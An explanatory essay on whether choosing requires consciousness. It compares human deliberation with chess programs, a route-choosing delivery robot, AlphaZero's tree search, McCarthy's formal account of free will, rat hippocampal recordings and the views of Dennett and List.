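# Is consciousness required for choice? Deliberation, evaluation and selection among options in people and artificial agents

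## What do "choice" and "consciousness" mean here?

Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether a system has to be conscious in order to choose. In the everyday sense, to choose is to settle on one of several possible actions. People usually think they do this consciously, by considering the alternatives, weighing them and deciding. But computer programs also settle on one of several alternatives, often after comparing them in great detail, and few people think a chess program feels anything. Whether choice requires consciousness affects how to describe such programs and how to interpret experiments in which people's decisions respond to things they never noticed. It also bears on much older disputes about free will and blame.

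In a chess game, a black pawn attacks a white knight. The woman playing White sees three squares where the knight could go. She pictures her opponent's likely reply to each move, dislikes two of the options, and after a minute moves the knight to the third square. Given the same position, a chess program generates the legal moves, follows each through a series of replies, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move with the best score, which is the same knight move.

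On one description, the woman and the program did the same thing. Each compared the available moves by where they led and played the one that came out best. On another description, only the woman chose. The program produced a move, and people say it "chose" one much as they say a car "refuses" to start. Both descriptions fit what happened on the board. People who give different descriptions may disagree about what goes on inside the program, what the word "choose" covers, or whether the player deserves credit for the move. We need definitions to work out which of these they disagree about.

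### Choosing and picking

An *option* is an action that a system represents as one it could take in its present situation. If the woman overlooked a strong queen move, it was not one of her options, even though the rules allowed it. It was still an option for the program, which lists every legal move. *Evaluation* assigns a value or rank to an option, usually based on its expected consequences. It can be rough, like disliking the look of a square, or more exact, like a numerical score. *Selection* is the step that settles which option the system carries out, by any mechanism, such as a rule that takes the highest number or a coin toss.

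*Choice* is selection that results from comparing options. This definition is meant to leave open whether choosing requires anything more, because that is the question in dispute. Taken literally, it makes the program a chooser, but someone who thinks that only conscious beings choose can reply that it describes only one part of choosing. *Deliberation* is working out and weighing reasons or consequences, over several steps, before selecting. Many choices involve hardly any deliberation. A shopper who sees two prices for the same milk and takes the cheaper carton has compared and chosen within a second.

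If the two cartons also cost the same, the shopper has no reason to prefer either. In *Opting*, the philosopher Ullmann-Margalit describes a person facing a bowl of sweets that all look identical. He may take only one and would rather have one than none, so he has a reason to take a sweet but no reason to take any particular one. If choosing means choosing for a reason, he cannot choose between them, and Ullmann-Margalit quotes Leibniz to that effect. Instead, he *picks*. She and Sidney Morgenbesser had drawn this distinction in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". On their definition, which Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when differences in their preferences determine which alternative they take. People pick when their preferences are symmetrical, which can happen in serious decisions too. For example, a patient whose doctors recommend two treatments equally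 may have to pick between them.

Reasons often rule out some options without singling out one. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, considers such cases, in which the agent has to fall back on some causal process unrelated to reasons. Suppose that two of the three squares are equally good for the knight. The woman has a reason to avoid the bad square but none to prefer either of the others, and her hand goes to the one on the left. The program's comparison also eliminates the bad square, but the program needs some other way to break the tie. A simple one is to keep whichever of the two moves came first in its list.

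Picking does not by itself favour either side of the dispute. The man with the sweets is awake and knows that he is taking one. The distinction between picking and choosing for reasons matters more for interpreting evidence. An experimenter who asks people to press a left or a right button, as they please, is studying picking, and applying the result to choices that people make for reasons requires a further argument.

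In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes choosing from acting voluntarily. He calls an act voluntary when it originates in the agent and the agent is aware of the particular circumstances. A man carried off by the wind does not act voluntarily, and neither does a man who wounds his sparring partner because he mistakenly believed that a button covered the point of his spear. Aristotle defines choice (*prohairesis*, also translated as "deliberate choice") more narrowly, as a desire, reached through deliberation, for something in one's own power. He holds that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose, and that an adult who acts on the spur of the moment has not chosen either.

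Aristotle also explains how deliberation proceeds. A doctor takes healing as his goal and deliberates only about how to achieve it. If several means would work, he looks for the easiest and best. If only one would, he asks how to bring that about, and keeps working backwards until he reaches something he can do himself, which is the first step he takes when he acts. If he finds that a step is impossible, for example because it needs money he cannot raise, he abandons the plan.

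Aristotle requires more of a chooser than comparing options. He says in Book VI that choice requires both intellect and a state of character, because it joins reasoning to the desire for an end. By that standard, the chess program wants nothing and so might not choose, whether or not it feels anything. The shopper with the milk might not choose either, for lack of deliberation. So when a modern author says that an animal or a program chooses and a reader of Aristotle denies it, they may agree about the animal or program and mean different things by "chooses". The awareness Aristotle requires for voluntary action is knowledge of facts, such as whom one is striking, with what, and to what end.

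### Experience and awareness

"Conscious" is at least as hard to define as "choose". Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, gave what is now the usual description of *experience*, or phenomenal consciousness. On this description, a creature is conscious exactly when being that creature is like something for the creature itself. Most bats find their way by the echoes of their own shrieks. Nagel assumes that this is like something for the bat, though humans have no means of imagining what. He adds that an account of a creature's functions or intentions does not capture its experience, since the same account could fit a robot that behaved like a person and experienced nothing. A more extreme case is the *philosophical zombie*, an imagined being that functions exactly as a person does but has no experience.

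Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguished experience, which is how a state feels, from access consciousness, which this report calls *awareness*. A state is conscious in the second sense when its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block gives speech the least weight of these because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have such states.

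Experience and awareness ordinarily go together, which is why one word covers both. Block describes cases meant to separate them. In one, someone deep in conversation realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. On Block's account, the person experienced the noise all along, but it became available to thought only at noon. His example of awareness without experience starts from blindsight. Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves some people with a blind area in their field of vision. If an experimenter flashes a line there and asks what they saw, they answer "nothing", yet some can guess reliably whether the line was vertical or horizontal. Block then imagines a patient who learns to prompt himself to guess, so that the knowledge of a line in the blind area simply comes to him, as the solution to a problem might. This patient, whom Block calls a superblindsighter,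 would be aware of the line without any visual experience of it. Apparently no such patients exist.

It is debatable how far a chess program has awareness in this sense. The number it assigns to a move helps control what it does, but the program can use that number only in one comparison, which falls well short of the general availability for reasoning that Block has in mind. A robot computationally identical to a person would have full awareness in this sense. Block thinks one can coherently imagine such a robot without experience, though he concedes that this is very controversial.

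Block uses this distinction to challenge an inference from blindsight. Blindsight patients do not act of their own accord on what lies in the blind area, and they seem to have no conscious sight of it. Several authors had concluded that consciousness must be what enables information to guide action. Block objects that the patients lack awareness as well as experience, and that the lack of awareness is enough to explain the failure, because being aware of something just is having it available for such uses. He allows that experience may contribute too, but the observation does not show that it does. Similarly, if people can use a piece of information in deciding only when they can also report it, that is evidence that deciding in this way requires awareness, but another premise is needed to conclude that it requires experience.

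Being a conscious creature also differs from being conscious of a particular thing. *How is consciousness related to freedom of action or will?* (2022) distinguishes consciousness as a property of agents from consciousness as a property of mental states, and wakefulness from experience. A vivid dream, for example, is experience without wakefulness. The woman at the chessboard is a conscious creature who may be unaware of the bishop in the far corner. "Unconscious choice" can therefore mean either choice by something that is never conscious of anything or choice by an ordinary person who is unaware of something about the choice. Evidence that people make choices of the second kind is not by itself evidence that something without any consciousness can choose.

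### What a decider may be conscious of

In *Free will without consciousness?* (2022), Mudrik, Gur Arie and colleagues make finer distinctions. They imagine a voter who enters the polling booth intending to vote for one candidate, reconsiders for a few minutes and votes for another. The voter later learns that the order of names on the ballot partly explains the decision. Suppose the chosen candidate's name was at the top. Their scheme distinguishes five things in this case.

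| What the decider may be conscious of | The voter in the booth | How it could be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anything at all | She is awake and has experiences | She is in a coma |
| The factors at work, outside her or within her | She sees which name is at the top; she may notice that she is tired | She never registers the order of the names, or her own tiredness |
| The outcome, or the action that carries it out | She knows whom she has decided on and that she is marking the ballot | Her pencil lands on the wrong line and she does not notice |
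| How the factors affected the outcome | She has no idea that the position helped the name | It is missing in this very case |
| The deciding itself | She knows that she is making up her mind | She marks her usual party out of habit while thinking about dinner |

By this scheme, the voter's decision was conscious in four respects and unconscious in the fifth, so there is no single answer to whether it was conscious. Mudrik and colleagues do not think a free decision has to meet every possible requirement of this kind. They argue that requiring awareness of all the factors would be excessive, because it would include all the prior causes of those factors. They also mention a higher level, being conscious that one is consciously deciding, and note that people rarely reach it in daily life, even in decisions they regard as free.

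Only the top row of the table concerns the capacity for experience. Mudrik and colleagues intend the other rows as questions about access, or awareness. The experiments they reviewed can show that someone was unaware of a factor or of its influence. But because all the people deciding were conscious creatures, the experiments cannot directly show whether something without experience could decide anything.

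The questions in the lower rows are about access, so they make some sense even for a machine. When the earlier program breaks a tie by keeping the first move in its list, the order of the list determines its move, much as the order of the names helped to determine the vote. Unless a programmer has added something to track this, nothing in the program represents the order's effect. The program and the voter are alike in this one respect, but most people would say that they differ in the top row.

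The voter's case also shows why it matters to separate picking from choosing. Sunstein remarks that people sometimes pick even in the voting booth. If she had faced two unknown candidates for a minor office and preferred neither, the top position would have settled a pick, and she might not mind learning of it. In Mudrik and colleagues' account, however, she deliberated, and the position influenced a decision she thought she was making for reasons, which is more disturbing to discover.

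### Three readings of "required"

"Choice requires consciousness" can be a claim about the concept of choice. On this reading, only a conscious being can count as choosing, just as a woman can't count as a widow while her husband is alive. No experiment could then reveal an unconscious chooser, only something that resembles choice from the outside. Someone who rejects the claim would have to challenge it with arguments about the concept and imagined cases.

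The claim that choice requires consciousness can also be a claim about human minds, that people, made as they are, cannot compare options and settle on one unless they are conscious. Experiments are the relevant evidence for this claim. But a result about people would not automatically apply to systems built differently, just as birds' need for feathers to fly does not mean that bats need them.

The claim can instead be about freedom and blame. On this view, something without consciousness might choose, but it would not choose freely and nobody could fairly hold it responsible. Philosophers who defend such a view often appeal to the control consciousness seems to give people over their actions, or to its part in recognising and acting on reasons.

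Each of these claims has two versions, because "consciousness" can mean experience or awareness. For instance, someone could hold that the concept of choice requires awareness of the options but not experience. On that view, a zombie could choose.

Ullmann-Margalit's main subject, which she calls *opting*, is an example of a requirement by concept. A person opts when she makes a big, irrevocable decision that will change what she believes and values, such as leaving her country for good to start another life. By definition, she knows at the time that the decision is of this kind and believes that she has a genuine choice. Ullmann-Margalit uses *converting* for cases where someone makes the same move but feels that there is no alternative. Opting therefore requires awareness, but this leaves open what the awareness does. An emigrant might know full well that her decision will change her life,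 while processes she is unaware of produce that decision and her awareness plays no part.

The idea of a person who spontaneously uses visual information without any visual experience is not contradictory. Block's superblindsighter is an imagined example. Real blindsight patients apparently cannot do this. If so, that is a limitation of human beings and does not follow from the concept of using information. Block warns, however, that the patients' failure does not show whether they lack experience or only access.

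Whether an agent chooses is a separate question from whether it is free or to blame. One can accept that the chess program chooses its moves and still find it absurd to blame the program for losing, on the ground that nothing unconscious can be to blame. Mudrik and colleagues point out that consciousness is not enough for freedom, since people under coercion decide consciously but are not free. Carron reads Aristotle as allowing that children and animals can be aptly praised and blamed for what they cause through their own conscious activity, even though they never choose anything in Aristotle's strict sense.

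## How can a system choose by searching a tree of options?

A program that chooses by looking ahead builds a *tree of options*. The tree's branches are possible actions and events, and its ends are outcomes with values. The program uses these values to rank the actions it could take now. A chess tree is far too large to write out in full, but a robot choosing between two routes needs only a small one.

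### A robot with two routes

A delivery robot at a depot can take a parcel to a customer through a tunnel or over a bridge. The tunnel is slow. The robot has a 0.9 chance of getting through in reasonable time, which its designers score as +5, and a 0.1 chance of a delay that makes the delivery worthless, which they score as 0. The bridge is faster, and a delivery that way scores +10, but there is a 0.3 chance that the robot will find the bridge closed.

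The program starts by generating the actions available at the depot, which are the tunnel and the bridge. It then predicts the results of each from a model, meaning stored information about what follows what and how probably. Three of the four possible results are final, so it can score them straight away. Standing in front of a closed bridge is a new situation in which the robot has to do something, so the program repeats the procedure from there. Suppose the only action it finds is to wait for the bridge to reopen, which scores −10. The program now passes the values back towards the start. Each route is worth the average of its results, weighted by their probabilities:

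Tunnel: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5

Bridge: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

The robot takes the tunnel. But suppose the model also includes turning back at the closed bridge and going the long way round, which scores −4. Turning back is better than waiting, so the closed bridge is now worth −4 instead of −10, and the calculation for the bridge changes:

Bridge: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−4) = 5.8

Now the robot sets off for the bridge, although the tunnel, the chance of a closure and the scores for each delivery are the same as before. Its first step changed because it can now turn back, which it would do on only three trips in ten. If the robot can only wait, the bridge has to be open on more than 72.5% of trips to beat the tunnel. If it can turn back, about 61% is enough. For this to work, the program has to represent turning back as an option. A robot that could physically turn round, but whose model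 left that out, would still take the tunnel.

The general rule is a short formula:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [r + V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of being in situation s. For each action a, the program considers every situation s′ that might follow. It adds the reward r for that step to the value of s′, multiplies the total by the probability p(s′ | s, a) that the action leads there, and sums the results. "Max" means that V(s) is the highest of these sums. V appears on both sides because the value of a situation depends on the values of the situations after it. The calculation stops at situations where nothing remains to be done, which have a value of 0. The robot then takes the action that gave the maximum at the depot.

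Searching a tree of options requires a list of actions, a model and a set of scores. The robot's designers set its scores, so the calculation is not evidence that a late parcel matters to the robot.

### Choosing against an opponent

The bridge closes or stays open regardless of the robot's goal. In chess, an opponent who is trying to win chooses the reply to each move, so averaging over the possible replies would be naive. The *minimax* rule assumes that the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program. The program takes the maximum value over actions on its own turns and the minimum on the opponent's.

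Suppose White can move a knight to any of three squares, and the program scores the resulting positions in pawns, with positive numbers good for White. On the first square, Black's two replies lead to +1 and +0.5. On the second, they lead to +3 and −1. If Black chose a reply by tossing a coin, the second square would be better, with an average of +1 against +0.75. If Black finds the best reply, the first square is worth +0.5 and the second is worth −1, so minimax ranks the first above the second.

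The program then looks at the third square and finds that Black's first reply there leads to −2. It can stop examining that square, because Black's other replies can't make it worth more than −2 and the program already has a move worth +0.5. This shortcut, *alpha-beta pruning*, saves a great deal of work without changing the result.

No program can follow chess to the end of the game from most positions. If each side has thirty legal moves at every turn, there are 729 million ways to play the next six moves, three by each player. A program therefore has to stop searching at some point and estimate how good the position is. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes this design as a search function combined with an evaluation function. Alan Turing proposed it in 1952, and it was the basis of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Programmers who took this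 approach wanted to try every move, because a move that looks harmless may lead to an attack that only a search will find.

The evaluation function can be simple arithmetic. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the one in the 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Stockfish measured features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, multiplied each by a weight, and added the results. The total was reliable only in quiet positions. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, it would be badly wrong. The program therefore played out any pending captures and checks before scoring a position.

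### Searching by sampling

Silver and colleagues' own program, AlphaZero, instead uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which samples some lines of play and leaves many others unexamined. Plaat recalls that this shocked researchers trained in minimax, because the method misses moves by design. But it worked much better than minimax in the board game Go.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. To search, the program runs many simulations, each of which starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. It adds that position, uses the network to estimate its value, and updates the average value of each move that led there. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) explains that the value changes sign at each turn because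 a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

In each position s along the way, the simulation follows the move a with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + C × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after this move. P(s, a) is the probability the network gave the move before any search. N(s) counts how often simulations have moved on from this position, and N(s, a) counts how often they did so with this move. C sets the weight of the second part of the sum relative to Q.

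The second part is large for moves that the search has rarely tried, because N(s, a) is in the denominator, and larger if the network gave them a high probability. It shrinks each time a simulation follows the move. *Chess AI* (2021) describes how the search relies heavily on the network's probabilities at first, then more and more on the sampled averages. An older rule, UCT, has no P, so its exploration has no prior guidance about which moves are promising (*Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, 2025).

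Suppose that the three knight moves have had 100 visits between them and that C is 1.

| Move | Average value Q | Network's probability P | Visits | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First square | 0.30 | 0.5 | 60 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Second square | 0.25 | 0.3 | 36 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Third square | 0.10 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The next simulation follows the third move, although it has the worst average, because four visits are too few to judge it reliably. If three more visits leave the average at 0.10, the total for that move falls to about 0.35, and the search returns to the first square. If those visits find better results, Q rises and the search continues with the third move.

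After a fixed number of simulations or a fixed time, the program has to move. *AlphaViT* (2024) describes how AlphaZero then plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest average would be less reliable, because an average based on very few visits can be high by luck. A move collects many visits only if it keeps looking good as the search goes deeper.

Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging may suit a neural network because errors in the network's estimates tend to cancel out over many positions. Minimax instead passes the largest errors up to the top of the tree, because a position that the network greatly overrates looks like the best one available. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, but AlphaZero lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

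Silver and colleagues call this selective search "arguably" more human-like. The program resembles people in examining few lines. Nobody built the two programs to have experiences, and we can explain their moves without supposing that they have any, so the resemblance has no obvious bearing on whether such a search feels like anything.

### Searching, remembering and reacting

A system can also settle on an action without looking ahead. The simplest way is to have a fixed response, such as always entering the tunnel when at the depot. A more flexible system stores a value for each action and compares these *cached* values when it has to act. After each trip, it moves the value of the route it took a little towards the score it got.

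Researchers call learning model-based when the system uses a model to predict what would follow each action, and model-free when it does not. Johnson (2008), in *On the use of cognitive maps*, a dissertation on how rats find their way, writes that a model-free system depends only on its current experience, whereas a model-based one also represents situations beyond it.

For example, suppose the robot made hundreds of trips when its only option at a closed bridge was to wait, and engineers then build a place for it to turn round.

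| How the robot selects | What it has stored | What it does at the depot | What it does after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | A rule for the depot | Follows the rule | Enters the tunnel |
| Cached values | About 4.5 for the tunnel and 4 for the bridge | Compares the two numbers | Keeps preferring the tunnel until trips over the bridge raise its number |
| Tree search | A model of the routes, with chances and scores | Works out what each route is worth | Takes the bridge as soon as the model includes turning back |

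The robot with cached values ranks the tunnel higher, so it will never learn that the bridge has improved unless it sometimes takes the bridge anyway. But it decides faster than the searching robot, because it looks up two numbers instead of working through the tree every time.

Experimenters use a similar change to find out how an animal is selecting its actions. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. A rat that predicts the result of pressing should stop, while one that relies on a stored value will go on for a while because pressing has been rewarding so far. Johnson cites studies in which animals responded to such a change early in training but, after long practice, kept doing what they had learned. The same animal can apparently move from one way of selecting to another while the task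 stays the same.

AlphaZero uses both stored recommendations and search. Its network's move probabilities are a kind of stored recommendation, available without any search. During training, Silver and colleagues ran 800 simulations for each move and adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to those the search produced. When a similar position came up later, the network could immediately provide some of what had previously taken hundreds of simulations to find.

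The robot that searches and the robot that compares cached values both compare options in some sense, but the robot with the fixed rule does not. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, would instead have distinguished the robots by whether they predict consequences.

### McCarthy's two formulas

McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, proposes that the most basic part of free will is just this: a system works out its possible actions and their consequences, decides which it prefers, and does it. He states the idea in situation calculus, a logical language that AI researchers use for reasoning about actions. For an actor with two possible actions, a1 and a2, in situation s, the theory consists of two formulas:

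Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s), s), s)

Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2

Result(a1, s) is the situation the actor expects if it does a1. The formula for Choose gives a1 if the actor prefers that situation to the one it expects from a2, and otherwise gives a2, so even this small system has a way of picking when the actor has no preference. The formula with Occurs adds that the actor does what it chooses.

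McCarthy's example is a man he calls greedy John. Action A1 would leave John with two million dollars and A2 with one million. John always prefers to be richer, so he does A1, and anyone who knew these facts could have predicted it.

McCarthy's account of freedom depends on how Result works. It gives one future for A1 and another for A2, but does not settle which action John takes. McCarthy calls this theory nondeterministic because, taken alone, it allows several possible futures. John needs such a theory to compare his options, since he has to work out what would happen if he did A2 even though he was never going to do it. The comparison then deterministically selects A1. John considers several futures in his reasoning, but the world follows only one course. McCarthy adds that the futures an actor considers are approximations good enough for deciding, not complete states of the world.

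McCarthy's kind of free will "does not require consciousness of having free will", nor any ability to talk about it. He thinks chess programs have it because they compare the consequences of different moves, though they aren't conscious of having it. A system needs additional structure to know that it has choices. The two formulas do not cover choosing in order to have more choices later, as when someone drives to work instead of cycling so that she can shop on the way home if she likes. McCarthy also thinks that people have a sensation of freedom because they can introspect on the stage at which they have identified their options but not yet selected one. He offers no experiment to support this.

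McCarthy denies that a chooser has to be aware of its own choosing. This is narrower than the claim that something without any experience can choose, but his formulas have no term for experience either, and his chess example suggests that he would accept the broader claim too. Someone who disagrees could start with Prefers, which McCarthy leaves unanalysed, saying that a substantial theory of it is beyond the scope of his paper. If preferring one situation to another required feeling, the formulas would depend on consciousness without including a term for it.

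By his standard, much behaviour involves no free will. A blink involves none because it is a direct reaction, but a person uses free will when deciding whether to push through some bushes after weighing the advantages against the risk of a scratched eye. He notes that practice often replaces comparison with an automatic response, so a skilled person may exercise less of this freedom than a beginner. His standard also concerns how a system works inside, so a program that looked up every move in a table would fail it however well it played. McCarthy (2000) had already argued that free will comes in degrees and that useful robots would need some of it.

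The AI researcher Gary Drescher drew a very similar distinction in *Made-Up Minds* (1991), between rules that go straight from a situation to an action and what he called the prediction-value paradigm, in which a system predicts the results of actions and assigns values to those results. His later book *Good and Real* (2006) calls a system that predicts and values in this way a choice machine. McCarthy thought that Drescher's notion corresponded "pretty well" to his own, although Drescher set it in a more elaborate theory.

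David McAllester, another AI researcher, makes the point about determinism in a blog post, *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005), using the example of a chess program that is still calculating. The program and the position already determine which move it will make, but it has not yet selected one and is still working out the consequences of several. McAllester sees no difference between this and his own situation when he says that he has two options and hasn't decided yet. He says that "The computer could move this pawn" is true if "could" means that the move is a legal option for the computer. In his view, being free means having options in this sense, which is compatible with selecting one deterministically.

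A reader of the post replied that a thrown rock would then have free will too, since it has the "option" of going in various directions, and its speed and angle determine which one it "chooses". McAllester's wording is open to this objection, because if options are only the actions that some set of rules permits, it is unclear why a rock can't have them. But a rock does not represent the paths it might take, and it does not follow one because it compared them. The chess program's move does depend on such a comparison, and the program might have made a different move if it had given that move a different value. So the objection does not show that the program lacks options, but McAllester's larger claim, that having options is all there is to being free, still needs more support.

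Another reader, an International Master in chess, remembered McAllester asking him in the 1980s how many moves he considered in a typical position. He said two or three, and McAllester could not believe it. The player now wondered whether his brain briefly considered every legal move unconsciously and discarded most of them, as a chess program does within milliseconds. This is only a guess about his own mind, but if it is right, part of the search happens before a player is aware of any options.

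### Rats at a junction

McCarthy doubted that animals do much comparing of the consequences of their options. He thought that a frog that sees two flies simply reacts to one of them. But suppose an area of the frog's brain became active in different ways depending on the kind of fly in its mouth, and the same activity occurred, more weakly, when the frog merely saw the fly. If a frog facing two flies showed the activity for one and then for the other, and consistently chose between them according to taste, he would accept that it was comparing consequences.

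Two years later, neuroscientists published something like the first half of this evidence, in rats. Researchers had known since the 1930s that a rat at a junction in a maze sometimes pauses and looks back and forth. They called this *vicarious trial and error*. According to Redish's *Vicarious trial and error* (2016), the term implied that the rat was thinking about the future. At other times, rats go straight on as if they had already decided. For decades, researchers had no way to find out what was happening in the brain during the pause.

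The method depends on place cells, neurons in a brain region called the hippocampus that fire when a rat is in a particular place. Once researchers know which place each cell responds to, they can record many cells at once and calculate the location that their activity represents. This is usually the rat's actual location. Johnson's dissertation shows that some of the apparent noise in these recordings is orderly activity representing somewhere else.

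Johnson trained rats on two mazes. One had a sequence of four T-junctions, with food on only one side after the last turn. The correct sequence stayed the same during a session but changed each day, so the rats had to relearn it. A rat turning at random would complete a lap without error about 6% of the time. The other maze had a single junction, and a low or high tone on the way to it told the rat whether the food would be on the left or the right. Johnson implanted electrodes to record from CA3, a part of the hippocampus.

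Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, report that as rats made a decision, the location represented by neural activity in CA3 ran ahead of the animal, first down one path and then down the other. These sweeps were very fast. In one example, reproduced in a 2008 blog post with the same title, the represented location is ahead of a paused rat mainly between 120 and 280 milliseconds. According to Johnson, the sweeps accompanied the rats' pausing and looking, and depended on the task and the rat's experience with it.

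Later studies recorded neural activity representing future paths in other settings. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, found it in an open arena, before rats set off for a remembered place. *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* used imaging instead of electrodes to record rats waiting in a start box before they went out to find one of three sand wells. About 64% of the cells active in the box represented the route out to the wells.

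These results are good evidence that rats represent paths they have not yet taken, which corresponds to generating actions and predicting results in the robot's procedure. They are much weaker evidence for the remaining steps, because a sweep down the left path does not show that the rat gave the path a value or turned left because that value was higher. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain’s ‘GPS system’ toggles between present and possible future paths*, Kenneth Kay and colleagues found that place cells switched rapidly and regularly between representing a rat's present path and a possible one. The switching became stronger as the rat approached the decision point, but it did not appear to directly control which path the rat took. Something else in the brain may use the sweeps to decide, or they may help the rat in some other way.

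The recordings also don't settle whether the rat is aware of the paths. The calculation turns the firing of cells into a location on a map. A programmer could similarly read out which future position AlphaZero is examining at a given moment, and this would not show that AlphaZero experiences anything. Representing a path is not by itself a sign that the animal is considering it either, because activity that represents a distant part of the maze also occurs when a rat has no turn to decide on. Johnson describes a rat sitting at a feeder while activity in its hippocampus represented a journey through the whole maze in 220 milliseconds. The same journey took rats 10 to 12 seconds on foot.

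A researcher could ask people what they had in mind at the junction. Johnson remarks that such processes are hard to assess even from people's reports, and harder to assess in other animals, so he turned to recordings. Recordings from one part of the hippocampus can't show how widely the information is available to the rat, so they leave open whether it has awareness in Block's sense. They also don't show what the rat experiences. The cells could fire in the same order whether the rat had a vivid image of each path as the activity swept along it or had no image and just found itself turning left.

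## When does selecting an option count as choosing?

A stone rolling down a hill passes to the left of a tree, but nobody thinks it chose its path. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. A self-driving car takes the ring road instead of driving through the town centre, and a company compares two sites for a factory and builds on the cheaper one. In each case one thing happened when, in some sense, something else could have. Some authors decide which of these were choices by asking how the system works inside. Others ask how best to predict or explain its behaviour, or how that behaviour came about.

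### Two programs with the same moves

Noughts and crosses has only a few thousand positions, so a programmer can work out the best move for each in advance and store the results in a table. A program with this table finds the current position and plays the move listed there. A second program, with no table, follows each legal move through to the end of the game and plays the one with the best result. If the programmer used the second program to fill in the table, the two will play every game identically.

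Only the searching program meets McCarthy's standard of comparing the consequences of its options. The thermostat compares the temperature with a setting, but it does not compare what would happen with the heating on and off.

The program with the table is slightly hard to classify because its move does result from a comparison, but another program made that comparison long before the game. Similarly, a commuter might once have worked out the best route to work and now drive it without thinking. It seems natural to say that the choice took place when the comparison did, and that the program with the table only carries it out.

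Watching the two programs play won't reveal which is which. In larger problems, behaviour can be good evidence of structure, because a table covering every case would be impossibly large. On this basis, McCarthy proposes an experiment in which an ape moves a lever left or right to knock a prize off a shelf. The prize bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. The experimenter can set the baffles in 64 ways. If an ape practises with 32 of these and then gets the other 32 right without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it can predict where the prize will go. He did not run the experiment. An ape that had found a short rule covering all 64 settings would also pass.

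*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) makes a similar point about deciding whether to walk or take the bus. A lookup table for this decision would need an entry for every combination of weather, delays, timing and goals. To do well in all of them, a system has to represent general facts, such as that rain makes walking worse. The paper's conditions for agency are close to McCarthy's. An agent must build a model of the world, use it to evaluate alternative actions, and be able to carry out the best one reliably. A robot taxi that scores routes by time, cost and comfort meets these conditions, but a thermostat does not.

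### Predicting a system by its beliefs and goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that does not require looking inside the machine. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* towards a system treats it as having beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do what makes sense given them. A system that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is what Dennett calls an intentional system. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (1996), he counts the chess computer Deep Blue as one. An opponent who knows nothing about its code can predict that it will move a threatened queen by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat. Dennett calls such states "skeletal versions" of human beliefs and desires, and thinks they fall slightly short of what legal guilt requires.

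We can already predict the stone's path from the slope and the stone's shape, so it doesn't help to add that the stone wants to reach the valley. One can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer, but this predicts only when the heating will come on. The two noughts-and-crosses programs make the same moves, so they are equally predictable and Dennett's test doesn't distinguish them. We therefore can't use the test to determine whether a comparison took place. Dennett also holds that free will depends on complexity. McCarthy disagrees, and thinks that greedy John, with his two actions and his preference for money, may be about as simple as a system with free will can be.

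### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, builds on Dennett's idea but sets three conditions for free will. The system must be an *intentional agent*, which pursues goals on the basis of beliefs and desires, or states that play the same role. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning different actions it could take. And it must have causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. When List raises his arm to vote yes, for example, the movement depends on his intention, unlike a reflex. He would not have raised his arm without the intention, and with it he would also have raised his arm in other similar circumstances.

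The second condition is closely connected with the first. A political scientist who explains why a woman voted for a party assumes that she could vote for any of several parties, assessed them by what she wanted, and voted on that basis. The explanation makes no sense unless she had options. List concludes that anyone who explains a system's behavior by its beliefs and goals already assumes that it has alternatives.

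To find out whether a system meets the conditions, List asks whether explaining it as a choosing agent is clearly better than explaining it in some other way. He thinks the chess computer fails this test. We can describe it as choosing among the legal moves by scoring them with an objective function, but we can also describe it as a device that goes from each board position to exactly one next position. The second description doesn't mention choice and, according to List, seems to explain the computer's play equally well. He reaches the same conclusion about the thermostat, but he thinks we often can't explain what people do without talking about choice.

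The table applies the three approaches to all the cases. Where an author does not discuss a case, the entry gives what his criterion implies.

| Case | McCarthy: does it compare consequences? | Dennett: do beliefs and goals predict it well? | List: does explaining it require choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | In a rudimentary way | No |
| Noughts and crosses by table | No | Yes, within the game | No |
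| Noughts and crosses by search | Yes | Yes, within the game | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-driving car | Yes, if it compares routes or manoeuvres | Yes | Perhaps, if other explanations are impractical |
| Company | Yes, if its procedures compare plans | Yes | Arguably yes |

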